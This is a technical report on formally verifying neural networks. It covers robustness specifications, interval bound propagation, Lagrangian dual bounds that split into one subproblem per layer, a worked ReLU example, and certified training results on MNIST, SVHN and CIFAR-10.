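# Which Neural Network Layers Can Be Verified Efficiently

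## What a network verifier has to prove

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because a test set covers only finitely many of the effectively infinite possible inputs. A network that scores well on the test set may still misclassify an image that differs from a test image by a change too small to notice. Verifiers, the programs that attempt the proof, matter most where one wrong output can have serious consequences, as in autonomous vehicles, robots or power grids. How long a proof takes depends a good deal on the network's layers, because many verifiers work through the network one layer at a time and solve a worst-case problem at each.

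### A network as a chain of layers

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Write x₀ for the input, for example the pixel values of an image strung out into one long vector. Layer k turns the vector xₖ into the next one by applying its transfer function hₖ:

xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The last vector, x_K, is the output. In a classifier, it holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. This notation follows *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on training networks that are easy to verify.

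An affine layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, h(x) = Wx + b. An activation function applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number separately. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A pooling layer shrinks the vector by replacing each small group of numbers with its largest member or its average. Many authors treat an affine step and the activation after it as a single layer, but here they count as two because they pose quite different problems for a verifier.

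### Robustness as a specification

A specification is the property to be proved. The one that dominates the field is robustness of an image classifier: take an image that the network classifies correctly, allow every pixel to change by at most some small ε, and require that no wrong class ever scores above the right one. For a wrong class i and the right class t, this means

(score of i) − (score of t) ≤ 0 for every allowed image.

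With ten classes, there are nine such inequalities, and a verifier can check them one at a time. Each is a special case of cᵀx_K + d ≤ 0, a linear inequality on the network's outputs. For robustness, the vector c has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position t, and zeros elsewhere, and d is zero.

The same form covers other requirements. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, use it for a network whose output must never fall when an input rises, and for an adversary who may alter only a limited number of pixels. (In that last case the inequality stays the same and only the set of allowed inputs changes.)

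A robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so it doesn't apply to other images or to the same image rotated by ten degrees. Researchers therefore attempt a proof for each image in a test set and report how often it fails. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure rate of 2.23% on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That figure includes images the network misclassified even without a perturbation.

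### Why a bound is a proof and a failed attack is not

A specification of this kind turns directly into an optimisation problem:

maximise cᵀx_K + d, subject to x₀ being an allowed input and xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ) at every layer.

The maximum is the largest violation of the specification. The property holds if the maximum is zero or less; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Some recent papers, including *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), solve the equivalent problem of flipping the sign and minimising a safety margin that should stay above zero.

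A verifier can prove that a property holds by finding an upper bound below zero on the largest violation, without computing the maximum itself. For example, if a calculation guarantees that the largest violation is at most −0.2, then every allowed input, including those nobody has tried, has a violation of −0.2 or lower. The proof is complete even if the calculation is crude.

An attack bounds the maximum from below. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an allowed image, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises a wrong class's score, and moves them back into the allowed range whenever they leave it. The maximum is at least as large as the value at any image PGD visits. A single positive value therefore refutes the property, but no number of negative values proves it, because the maximum may still be positive. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out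 in *Convex Optimization* that local search in general gives no information about the distance to the global optimum.

This gap occurs in real networks. Gowal and colleagues describe a small convolutional network classifying a handwritten eight. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassified image, but exhaustive search found an allowed image that the network classified as a two.

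In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained 26 small networks to answer correctly around each chosen input except at one planted point. They then discarded every planted counterexample that they could find with strong attacks, using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second suite of attacks called AutoAttack, which left 206 counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 per coordinate from inputs that the network got right, which helps explain why the attacks missed them. Because the networks are artificial and the remaining counterexamples were selected for evading attacks, the number doesn't estimate how often failed attacks mislead people in practice. It does show that a counterexample can exist even when a very thorough attack fails to find one, so a failed attack is not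 a proof.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every property, true or false, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) classifies the field's methods by these criteria. All the methods it surveys are sound, but only some are complete.

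Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for everything is sound. Building a sound verifier that returns few unknowns is hard.

It is also the hardest property for outsiders to check. Anyone can test a counterexample by running it through the network, but there is no such test for a "holds" answer. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of the field's annual competition generally do not know the true answers to their own problems, so they put the burden of proof on whichever tool reports a violation. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a single false proof cancels the points from fifteen correct answers.

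The penalty is needed because a sound method can have unsound code, even for average pooling, which is mathematically among the easiest layers. On one SoundnessBench network with an average-pooling layer and nine planted counterexamples, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported all nine false properties as proved. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a software library that both tools shared. The library assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, which was false for this network. The developers have since fixed the error.

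Many verifiers model a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), sound bounding methods correctly bound the full-precision value, but the deployed network computes a slightly different one. This rarely matters when a property holds by a wide margin. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close to the boundary, the verdict on a counterexample can depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

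### What exact search costs

A simple method computes the largest violation exactly for a ReLU network. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (it outputs zero). Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network becomes one affine function, and a standard linear-programming solver can find its maximum quickly. The largest violation is the largest of these maxima over all combinations of states.

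If the allowed inputs leave n ReLUs undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about a million billion for n = 50. Good solvers discard most combinations without examining them, so they usually do much better than the worst case. But the problem is NP-hard, and nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Li and colleagues still measured exponential growth in solving time as the number of undecided ReLUs rose. According to Dvijotham and colleagues, early work on exact methods typically used networks with a few hundred hidden units. Verifiers can now handle far larger networks, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes those with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

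Bounding methods compute an upper bound on the largest violation rather than its exact value, and the computation they need grows modestly with the size of the network. A bound below zero proves the property, but a bound above zero is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose. These methods are therefore sound but incomplete. For a user with ten thousand images to check, a quick answer on most and "unknown" on the rest is often more useful than an exact solver that may never finish the first.

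### Boxes and interval bound propagation

The simplest bounding method, interval bound propagation, works with boxes. A box is a set of vectors in which each coordinate has its own lower bound l and upper bound u. The images within ε of a given image in every pixel form a box. Interval bound propagation passes this box through the network one layer at a time. For each coordinate of a layer's output, it computes the smallest and largest values possible when the layer's input is in its box, and these bounds define the next box. The final box bounds the class scores. If the highest possible score of every wrong class is below the lowest possible score of the right one, the network is robust at that image.

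Interval bound propagation takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, according to Gowal and colleagues. Its bounds are loose on networks that weren't trained with it in mind, because a box discards all information about how coordinates move together. For example, consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden values a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output a + b − 1.5, which must never exceed zero. Since a + b = |x|, the output is at most −0.5 and the property holds. Interval bound propagation finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and therefore that the output is at most 0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the box includes the corner a = b = 1, which no input produces.

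One remedy is to split the problem. For x between 0 and 1, b is always zero and the upper bound drops to −0.5. The other half works the same way, and the two halves together prove the property. This method, called branch and bound, splits a verification problem into smaller ones and bounds each until all are settled. With enough splits, it can make an incomplete method complete, but the exponential running time returns because the number of subproblems can double with each round. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) limits this growth by tightening bounds between splits, which removed as much as 96% of the subproblems on some benchmarks.

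### Convexity and multipliers

The other remedy is a better bound, which verifiers compute using ideas from convex optimisation. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph. For example, x² is convex but the S-shaped sigmoid is not. Algorithms can efficiently and reliably minimise a convex function over a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. But the verification problem's constraints xₖ₊₁ = hₖ(xₖ) force the solution to lie on bent or curved graphs, which are not convex sets.

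The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the set. The graph of ReLU between −1 and 1 is a bent line, and its hull is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A verifier can replace the graph with this triangle and still get a valid upper bound, because the triangle includes every point that the network can reach, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise. In the toy network, the triangles limit a to at most (1 + x)/2 and b to at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is then at most 1 and the output at most −0.5, which proves the property without any cutting.

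A Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, is a weight on the amount by which a constraint is violated. The verifier lets a take any value in its box, without requiring it to equal ReLU(x), and adds λ(a − ReLU(x)) to the quantity it is maximising. It does the same for b. With λ = 0, a mismatch doesn't change that quantity, and the maximum is 0.5, the same useless bound as before. With λ = −1, the free a and b cancel out, leaving |x| − 1.5, which has a maximum of −0.5.

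Both numbers are valid upper bounds, and so is the result for any other λ. When a and b are the network's own values, the mismatch is zero and the added terms vanish, so the relaxed problem includes every value that the true problem can reach. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the corresponding result for minimisation, where the relaxed problem gives a lower bound. A poor choice of λ can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid, so a verifier can search for good multipliers by any method and stop whenever the bound falls below zero. The multipliers at that point are the certificate. The 2018 dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues puts such multipliers on the links between all the layers of a network. This splits the large maximisation into separate small ones, and the type of layer determines how hard each one is to solve.

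## The worst-case problem each layer must make easy

The algebra that splits the maximisation into one problem per layer works for any layers, but the split is useful only if each layer makes one particular expression easy to maximise over a box.

### One problem per layer

Take a network with three layers, so that x₁ = h₀(x₀), x₂ = h₁(x₁) and x₃ = h₂(x₂). The verifier wants the maximum of cᵀx₃ + d over the allowed inputs. It drops the three equations, lets x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary independently, and adds a multiplier term for each equation it dropped:

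cᵀx₃ + d + λ₀ᵀ(x₁ − h₀(x₀)) + λ₁ᵀ(x₂ − h₁(x₁)) + λ₂ᵀ(x₃ − h₂(x₂)).

Each λₖ is a vector with one multiplier for every coordinate of layer k's output. The verifier also constrains each xₖ to a box, lₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ uₖ, that it computes beforehand, for example by interval bound propagation.

In the original problem these boxes are redundant, because the equations already keep every vector inside them. Once the equations are removed, only the boxes keep the vectors bounded. Tighter boxes give tighter bounds, and Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the verifier can tighten a box with the same method, by taking a single hidden coordinate as the quantity to maximise.

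The next step is to collect the terms that involve the same vector:

- x₀ appears only in −λ₀ᵀh₀(x₀)
- x₁ appears only in λ₀ᵀx₁ − λ₁ᵀh₁(x₁)
- x₂ appears only in λ₁ᵀx₂ − λ₂ᵀh₂(x₂)
- x₃ appears only in (c + λ₂)ᵀx₃

No term mixes two vectors, and neither do the boxes. The verifier can therefore maximise each line separately and add up the results. The last line takes no effort: each coordinate of x₃ goes to its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and to its lower bound otherwise. All the other lines have the same form, the layer subproblem:

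maximise μᵀx − λᵀh(x), subject to l ≤ x ≤ u.

Here μ holds the multipliers on the link into the layer, and λ holds those on the link out of it. The first layer has no link into it, so its μ is zero. A network with K layers has K of these subproblems, plus the easy one at the output.

If the first layer is affine, its subproblem is to maximise a linear function of the input, so the verifier can handle any input set that makes this easy, not only a box. For example, if an adversary may alter at most k pixels, the verifier can compute the most each pixel could add by itself and sum the k largest gains.

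### What makes a layer simple

In their paper on training verifiable networks, Dvijotham and colleagues call a transfer function h simple if one can efficiently solve the layer subproblem for fixed μ, λ, l and u. They say "efficiently" is intentionally ambiguous. A closed-form solution qualifies, and so does a numerical one from convex optimisation, provided the verifier can compute it quickly.

The vagueness doesn't affect the correctness of the proofs, since a slow subproblem only makes a verifier slower. A stricter term might also misclassify some layers. Polynomial time, the usual formal standard, includes algorithms that are far too slow to run repeatedly at every layer of a large network.

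A layer can be simple at one size and not at another. Suppose a verifier tries 1,000 evenly spaced values for each coordinate of a layer with 20 inputs. This takes 20,000 evaluations if the layer acts on each coordinate separately, but 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, if all 20 coordinates interact.

Convexity is a poor guide to which layers are simple. Suppose that h is convex and has a single output. When λ is positive, μᵀx − λh(x) is concave, and maximising it over a box is a standard convex problem. When λ is negative, the function to maximise is convex. Its maximum is at a corner of the box, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and the problem is NP-hard even for convex quadratic functions. A layer is simple only if the maximisation is easy for both signs of λ. A layer of sigmoids is simple, even though the sigmoid is neither convex nor concave, because the maximisation splits into problems with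 one variable each.

Whether a layer is simple also depends on how the network is divided into layers. Dvijotham and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids. Verifying such a network requires maximising a weighted sum of sigmoids, each applied to an affine function of the input. This is the subproblem, with μ = 0, for a single layer that combines the affine step with the sigmoid. So the combined layer isn't simple unless P = NP, although both of its parts are simple. It therefore helps to count an affine step and the activation after it as two layers.

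### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Write f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the maxima of the four lines above. Now take any allowed input and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the vectors that the network actually computes from it, so that h₀(x₀) = x₁ and so on. These vectors lie in their boxes, so none of the four expressions can exceed its maximum:

- −λ₀ᵀx₁ ≤ f₀
- λ₀ᵀx₁ − λ₁ᵀx₂ ≤ f₁
- λ₁ᵀx₂ − λ₂ᵀx₃ ≤ f₂
- (c + λ₂)ᵀx₃ ≤ f₃

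Adding the four inequalities cancels everything on the left except cᵀx₃, so the violation cᵀx₃ + d is at most f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + d for any choice of multipliers. If a box leaves out a vector that the network can produce, the inequality for that layer may fail, which would invalidate the proof.

The bound is also a convex function of the multipliers. For fixed x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the expression with the multiplier terms is affine in the λs. The bound is the maximum of these affine functions, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. The layers only determine which affine functions are included, so the bound is convex however irregular the layers are. Unlike an attack, a verifier searching for better multipliers therefore can't get stuck in a local optimum.

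### A worked example

Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

From here on, x₁ and x₂ are the two input numbers, not layer outputs. The true maximum is 2, which is easy to check by hand. If both ReLUs are on, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2.

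As a network, f has three layers:

- an affine layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, each between −2 and 2
- a ReLU layer computes a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂), each between 0 and 2
- an affine layer computes the output y = a₁ + a₂, between 0 and 4

Set every multiplier on the last two links to −1. All the terms in y, a₁ and a₂ then cancel, as they did in the earlier toy network. What remains are the multipliers on the first affine layer, which tie z₁ and z₂ to the input. Give both the same value λ. The verifier now has three small problems:

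- maximise −λ(x₁ + x₂) − λ(x₁ − x₂), which equals −2λx₁, over the input box
- maximise λz₁ + ReLU(z₁) for z₁ between −2 and 2
- maximise λz₂ + ReLU(z₂) for z₂ between −2 and 2

With λ = 0, the input problem contributes nothing and each ReLU problem contributes 2, so the bound is 4. Interval bound propagation also gives 4, because setting every multiplier in a network to zero reproduces plain bound propagation, as Dvijotham and colleagues note.

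With λ = −1/2, the input problem is to maximise x₁, whose maximum is 1. Each ReLU problem is to maximise −z/2 + ReLU(z), which equals |z|/2 and reaches 1 at both ends of the interval. The bound is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

| λ | Input problem | Two ReLU problems | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1/4 | 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| −1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −3/4 | 3/2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The bound falls to 3 and then rises, which is consistent with convexity. At λ = −1 it is still correct, but looser than with no multipliers.

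One can write the proof for λ = −1/2 without multipliers. On its interval, each ReLU satisfies ReLU(z) ≤ 1 + z/2. Adding the two inequalities gives f(x) ≤ 2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. Since (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁ ≤ 1, the output is at most 3.

To find good multipliers, Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. The verifier solves the subproblems, measures the mismatch between their solutions, and moves the multipliers in the opposite direction. In the example, at λ = 0, the ReLU problems have their maxima at z = (2, 2). The expression to maximise in the input problem is zero, so every input is a solution. The verifier can choose the centre, (0, 0), which the affine layer maps to (0, 0). The mismatch is then (2, 2), and moving by a quarter of it in the opposite direction takes both multipliers to −1/2. Real networks need many steps, and the right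 step size is rarely so obvious.

This method needs boxes on z, a and y. Without them, the maximum could be finite only if the terms in a₁, a₂ and y cancelled exactly, which would force the multipliers on the last two links to be −1. The verifier would then have to maximise λz + ReLU(z) over all real z, and this maximum is infinite for every λ.

### The geometry behind the best bound

No multipliers can bring this bound below 3, and the reason is geometric. The graph of a layer is the set of pairs (x, y) with x in the box and y = h(x). The layer subproblem maximises μᵀx − λᵀy over that graph, and this expression is linear in (x, y) for any h.

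A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, and a linear function's value at an average is the average of its values, which can't exceed the largest of them. So the verifier would get the same answer if it replaced the layer's graph with its hull. Equivalently, a layer is simple if one can efficiently maximise linear functions over the convex hull of its graph.

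The layer-wise convex relaxation replaces every layer's graph with its hull and keeps the links between layers. Each subproblem has the same maximum over the hull as over the graph, so the bound from any multipliers also holds for every output the relaxed network can produce.

In the example, the hull of each ReLU's graph is the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At the input (1, 0), both z₁ and z₂ are 1, and the triangle lets a₁ and a₂ each reach 1.5. The relaxed network can therefore output 3, so any valid upper bound on its output must be at least 3. The real network outputs 2 at that input. The difference arises because the relaxation lets both ReLUs exceed their true values by 0.5 at the same time.

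The reverse also holds under mild conditions: the best multipliers lower the bound to the relaxation's maximum. Dey, Meunier and Morán (2025), in *Geoffrion’s Theorem Beyond Finiteness and Rationality*, trace the result to integer programming, where Held and Karp introduced Lagrangian relaxation in 1970 for the travelling salesman problem and Geoffrion proved the equality in 1974. The equality can fail. In one example from the 2025 paper, the hull problem has a minimum of 0, but every choice of multipliers gives a lower bound of minus infinity.

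Their counterexamples all involve infinite sets of integer points with an irrational boundary. In a network, the boxes keep every set bounded. For ReLU networks, the hulls are also polytopes, shapes with finitely many flat faces, and one of Dey and colleagues' new theorems covers that case.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the equality for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and non-overlapping max-pooling. One usually proves such a result by checking Slater's condition, which here requires a point strictly inside the relaxed constraints. They describe a small network in which a tightened box, of the kind branch and bound produces, leaves no such point. Their proof avoids the condition by showing that perturbing the constraints changes the relaxation's optimum only gradually.

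Their theorem assumes that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same input. The hull is then the set of points where each output lies between the greatest convex function below the layer's function and the smallest concave function above it. When outputs share inputs, the hull may have no such simple description. The outputs of an affine layer can share inputs without causing difficulty, because the graph of an affine function over a box is already convex and the relaxation adds no points to it.

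### The link to Ehlers's linear program

For ReLU networks, this relaxation was already in use before the dual method. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes the possible outputs a of a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These are the three sides of the triangle, and together with the equations of the affine layers they form a linear program. Ehlers used this program in a search over the on and off states of the ReLUs to discard whole groups of combinations at once. In the example above, the third inequality is a ≤ 1 + z/2 and the program's maximum is 3.

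Dvijotham and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 of the dual paper that, for ReLU networks, their method is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program. The linear program has separate multipliers for the lower and upper sides of each triangle, while the dual method has one multiplier per ReLU. Eliminating the extra multiplier reduces both formulations to the largest value of μz − λa at the triangle's three corners, which is also the closed-form solution of the ReLU subproblem.

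The two methods have the same optimum, but the dual method, which uses multipliers, has other advantages. The verifier can stop it early and still have a valid upper bound, whereas a solver that improves a point inside the relaxed set has no upper bound until it finishes. The dual method also extends to activations other than ReLU. The hull of a tanh graph has curved edges, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, but the subproblem is still a maximisation over one variable.

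Many faster verifiers in effect use particular multipliers without searching for them. According to De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, methods that pass linear bounds backwards through a network are equivalent to computing one fixed set of multipliers in a single backward pass and evaluating a dual bound there. In the example, that pass gives a multiplier of −1/2, the negative of the slope of the triangle's upper side. This multiplier is optimal, but those from a backward pass generally aren't, so a search can find a better bound. De Palma and colleagues also derive a different dual problem for the same relaxation. It has the same optimum, but for ReLU networks the bounds it gives before reaching that optimum are at least as tight as those of the 2018 method.

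Linear multipliers alone cannot bring the bound below the relaxation's maximum. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by replacing the linear term λᵀx with an arbitrary function of x. It presents the method for networks with random components, but the method also applies to ordinary ones. In the example, λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ has a separate multiplier for each coordinate. If we replace it with −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the ReLU problems contribute nothing and the bound becomes exactly 2.

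However, the input problem is now to maximise ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is the original problem. Berrada and colleagues describe a trade-off in which richer multipliers can give tighter bounds, up to the exact answer, but make the subproblems harder. Linear multipliers keep the subproblems easy for the common layers, but the best bound they can give is that of the layer-wise relaxation.

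### Safe and unsafe errors in a subproblem

The proof that any multipliers give a valid bound requires only that each fₖ be at least as large as the true maximum of its subproblem. Overestimating that maximum makes the bound looser but still valid. If the verifier underestimates it, the sum may fall below the network's true maximum, and the verifier can then certify a false claim.

In the example with λ = −1/2, each ReLU problem has a maximum of 1. Suppose a faulty solver checks only z = 0 and returns 0 for both. The total is then 1 instead of 3, and the verifier certifies that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though the input (1, 0) gives 2.

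Smaller underestimates may go unnoticed. The correct bound here is 3 and the true maximum is 2, so a solver could underestimate the bound by up to 1 in total and still happen to produce a valid one. Tests can therefore miss a faulty solver when the relaxation is loose.

This danger exists for any layer without a closed-form solution. For an unfamiliar activation function, the obvious fallback is to evaluate μz − λh(z) at many grid points and take the largest value. Both 2018 papers mention this approach, discretisation, as a general way to solve the problem in one dimension. But the true maximum may lie between two grid points, in which case the largest value on the grid is an underestimate.

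Dvijotham and colleagues also give a safe alternative. The verifier cuts the interval into pieces and bounds μz and −λh(z) separately on each piece. If h never decreases, each term is largest at an endpoint of the piece. Adding the two bounds gives an upper bound for that piece, and the largest of these is an upper bound for the whole interval.

The true maximum of −z/2 + ReLU(z) for z between −2 and 2 is 1. Bounding the two terms separately over the whole interval gives 1 + 2 = 3. Doing this on four equal pieces and taking the largest result gives 1.5, and using 400 pieces gives 1.005. With 400 pieces for each ReLU, the bound on the network is 3.01, which is still valid and nearly as tight as the exact maximum of 3.

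Berrada and colleagues let their method solve the subproblems approximately while it searches for multipliers. Every set of multipliers is allowed, so an inaccurate solution can at worst send the search in a poor direction. For the final multipliers, they require either the exact value of the bound or a guaranteed overestimate.

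## Why the problem has to be cheap: the cost of verification and training

A verifier solves each layer's subproblem many times over, so a layer is simple in practice only if each solution costs almost nothing. For a whole test set, the number of solutions is

layers × multiplier updates × wrong classes × test inputs.

The small convolutional network in Dvijotham and colleagues' paper on training verifiable networks has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with a ReLU after each except the last. This makes seven layers if affine steps and activations are counted separately. MNIST has 10,000 test images with nine wrong classes each, so computing the bound once for every pair of image and wrong class requires solving 630,000 layer subproblems. With 20 rounds of multiplier updates, the total is 12.6 million, and each ReLU subproblem consists of one small maximisation per unit.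 The verifier can save some of this work if it stops updating the multipliers for a pair once the bound falls below zero, and skips an image's remaining classes once it fails to rule out one of them.

Training requires even more computation because the weights change at every step, so the bounds from the previous step no longer apply. Dvijotham and colleagues trained on MNIST for 90 passes over its 60,000 training images, using an image 5.4 million times in total. Bounding all nine wrong classes each time would require solving 340 million layer subproblems, even without searching for good multipliers.

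Branch and bound also multiplies the amount of computation, because it repeats the calculation for every piece it splits a problem into. This report calls these pieces "branches" to distinguish them from the layer subproblems.

### From 300 seconds to 15 milliseconds

In the 2018 dual paper, Dvijotham and colleagues gave each method up to 300 seconds per verification problem, meaning one test image and one wrong class. An image with nine wrong classes could therefore take up to 45 minutes, and the whole MNIST test set up to 312 days on one machine. A user with many machines might accept this for a single check of a finished network. But in training, at 300 seconds per bound and nine bounds per visit, the 5.4 million visits above would take about 460 years. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that their bound is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training could lower it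 directly, but they leave this to future work.

The follow-up paper produced MNIST networks so easy to verify that 15 milliseconds per test image gave nearly optimal bounds. At that rate, the whole test set takes two and a half minutes.

The two figures come from different networks, and the networks, rather than the verifier, account for much of the difference. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried to verify adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on images that an attack such as PGD has perturbed. They could not get a useful bound for any convolutional network of this kind. They could get useful bounds for smaller, fully connected networks, but these bounds were weaker than those for their own networks at every time limit they tried.

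### A second network that predicts the multipliers

Their method, predictor-verifier training, trains two networks at once. The predictor classifies images. The verifier network takes the predictor's hidden values and the correct label, and outputs a full set of multipliers. The training loss is

(1 − κ) × (classification loss) + κ × (a term that grows with the verified bound),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much provable robustness counts. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower this loss. The verifier network learns multipliers that tighten the bound, and the predictor learns weights for which a tight bound exists. To keep training stable, ε starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first half of the run.

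Any multipliers give a valid bound, so a proof can use a neural network's predictions of them even though those predictions are only approximate. This approach would fail with an earlier method by Kolter and Wong, which trains on a dual of Ehlers's linear program. There, the multipliers must satisfy constraints that an approximate prediction could violate.

Replacing a separate search for each image with one pass through the verifier network saves computation. This assumes that similar images have similar best multipliers, so that a network can learn the pattern.

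The next table compares the results. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the verifier can't prove robust. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Test error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
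| MNIST, 0.1 | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

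A verified error of 100% means that the verifier could not prove a single image robust, not that adversarial training failed. On MNIST, PGD attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained network on fewer than 5% of images, and on SVHN that network resisted attack better than the other two networks. The CIFAR-10 result was, as far as Dvijotham and colleagues knew, the first for networks trained to be verified, but the classifier has little practical use because it gets half of its unperturbed images wrong.

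The method matched Kolter and Wong's MNIST result in 6 minutes, whereas their training took 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics processor (GPU). It reached its best result in 20 minutes. After allowing for the difference in hardware, Dvijotham and colleagues estimated that their method was roughly 25 times faster.

To measure how much the multipliers contributed, they also trained networks with every multiplier fixed at zero, which amounts to interval bound propagation. On MNIST the verified error was 5.00% with zero multipliers and 4.44% with predicted ones. The better of two verifier designs lowered it from 45.92% to 41.52% on SVHN and from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10. (These CIFAR-10 figures are below the 73.33% in the table because the comparison used κ = 1, which sacrifices even more ordinary accuracy.) Predicted multipliers gave lower error on all three datasets, but the paper gives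 one figure per setting with no spread, and the margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small. Plain intervals already beat Kolter and Wong's 5.82% on MNIST, which in hindsight was the more important result.

### Why certified training went back to intervals

Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues dropped the multipliers and trained on interval bounds alone, which gave the verified error of 2.23% on MNIST mentioned earlier. Intervals still dominate certified training, which is any training on a loss that includes a verified bound. The state-of-the-art methods all rely on interval bound propagation, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

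Surprisingly, training with intervals, the loosest bounds, produces the best networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives two explanations from earlier work. First, tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous in the weights, and therefore harder to minimise. Second, interval training pushes the weights towards values for which intervals lose little information. So the looseness that makes intervals useless on an ordinary network largely disappears on a network trained with them.

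Training on interval bounds alone restricts the weights so strongly that ordinary accuracy suffers. Current methods therefore mix in adversarial training:

- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss at an attacked image and the interval loss.
- SABR propagates a smaller box, centred on an attacked image, in place of the full one.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, combines the interval loss with a term that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained teacher.

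None of these losses is an upper bound on the true worst case, so any proof has to come from a separate verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, after training.

The gains over plain intervals depend heavily on ε. Certified accuracy, in the next table, is 100% minus the verified error.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals alone | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% |
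| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.19% |

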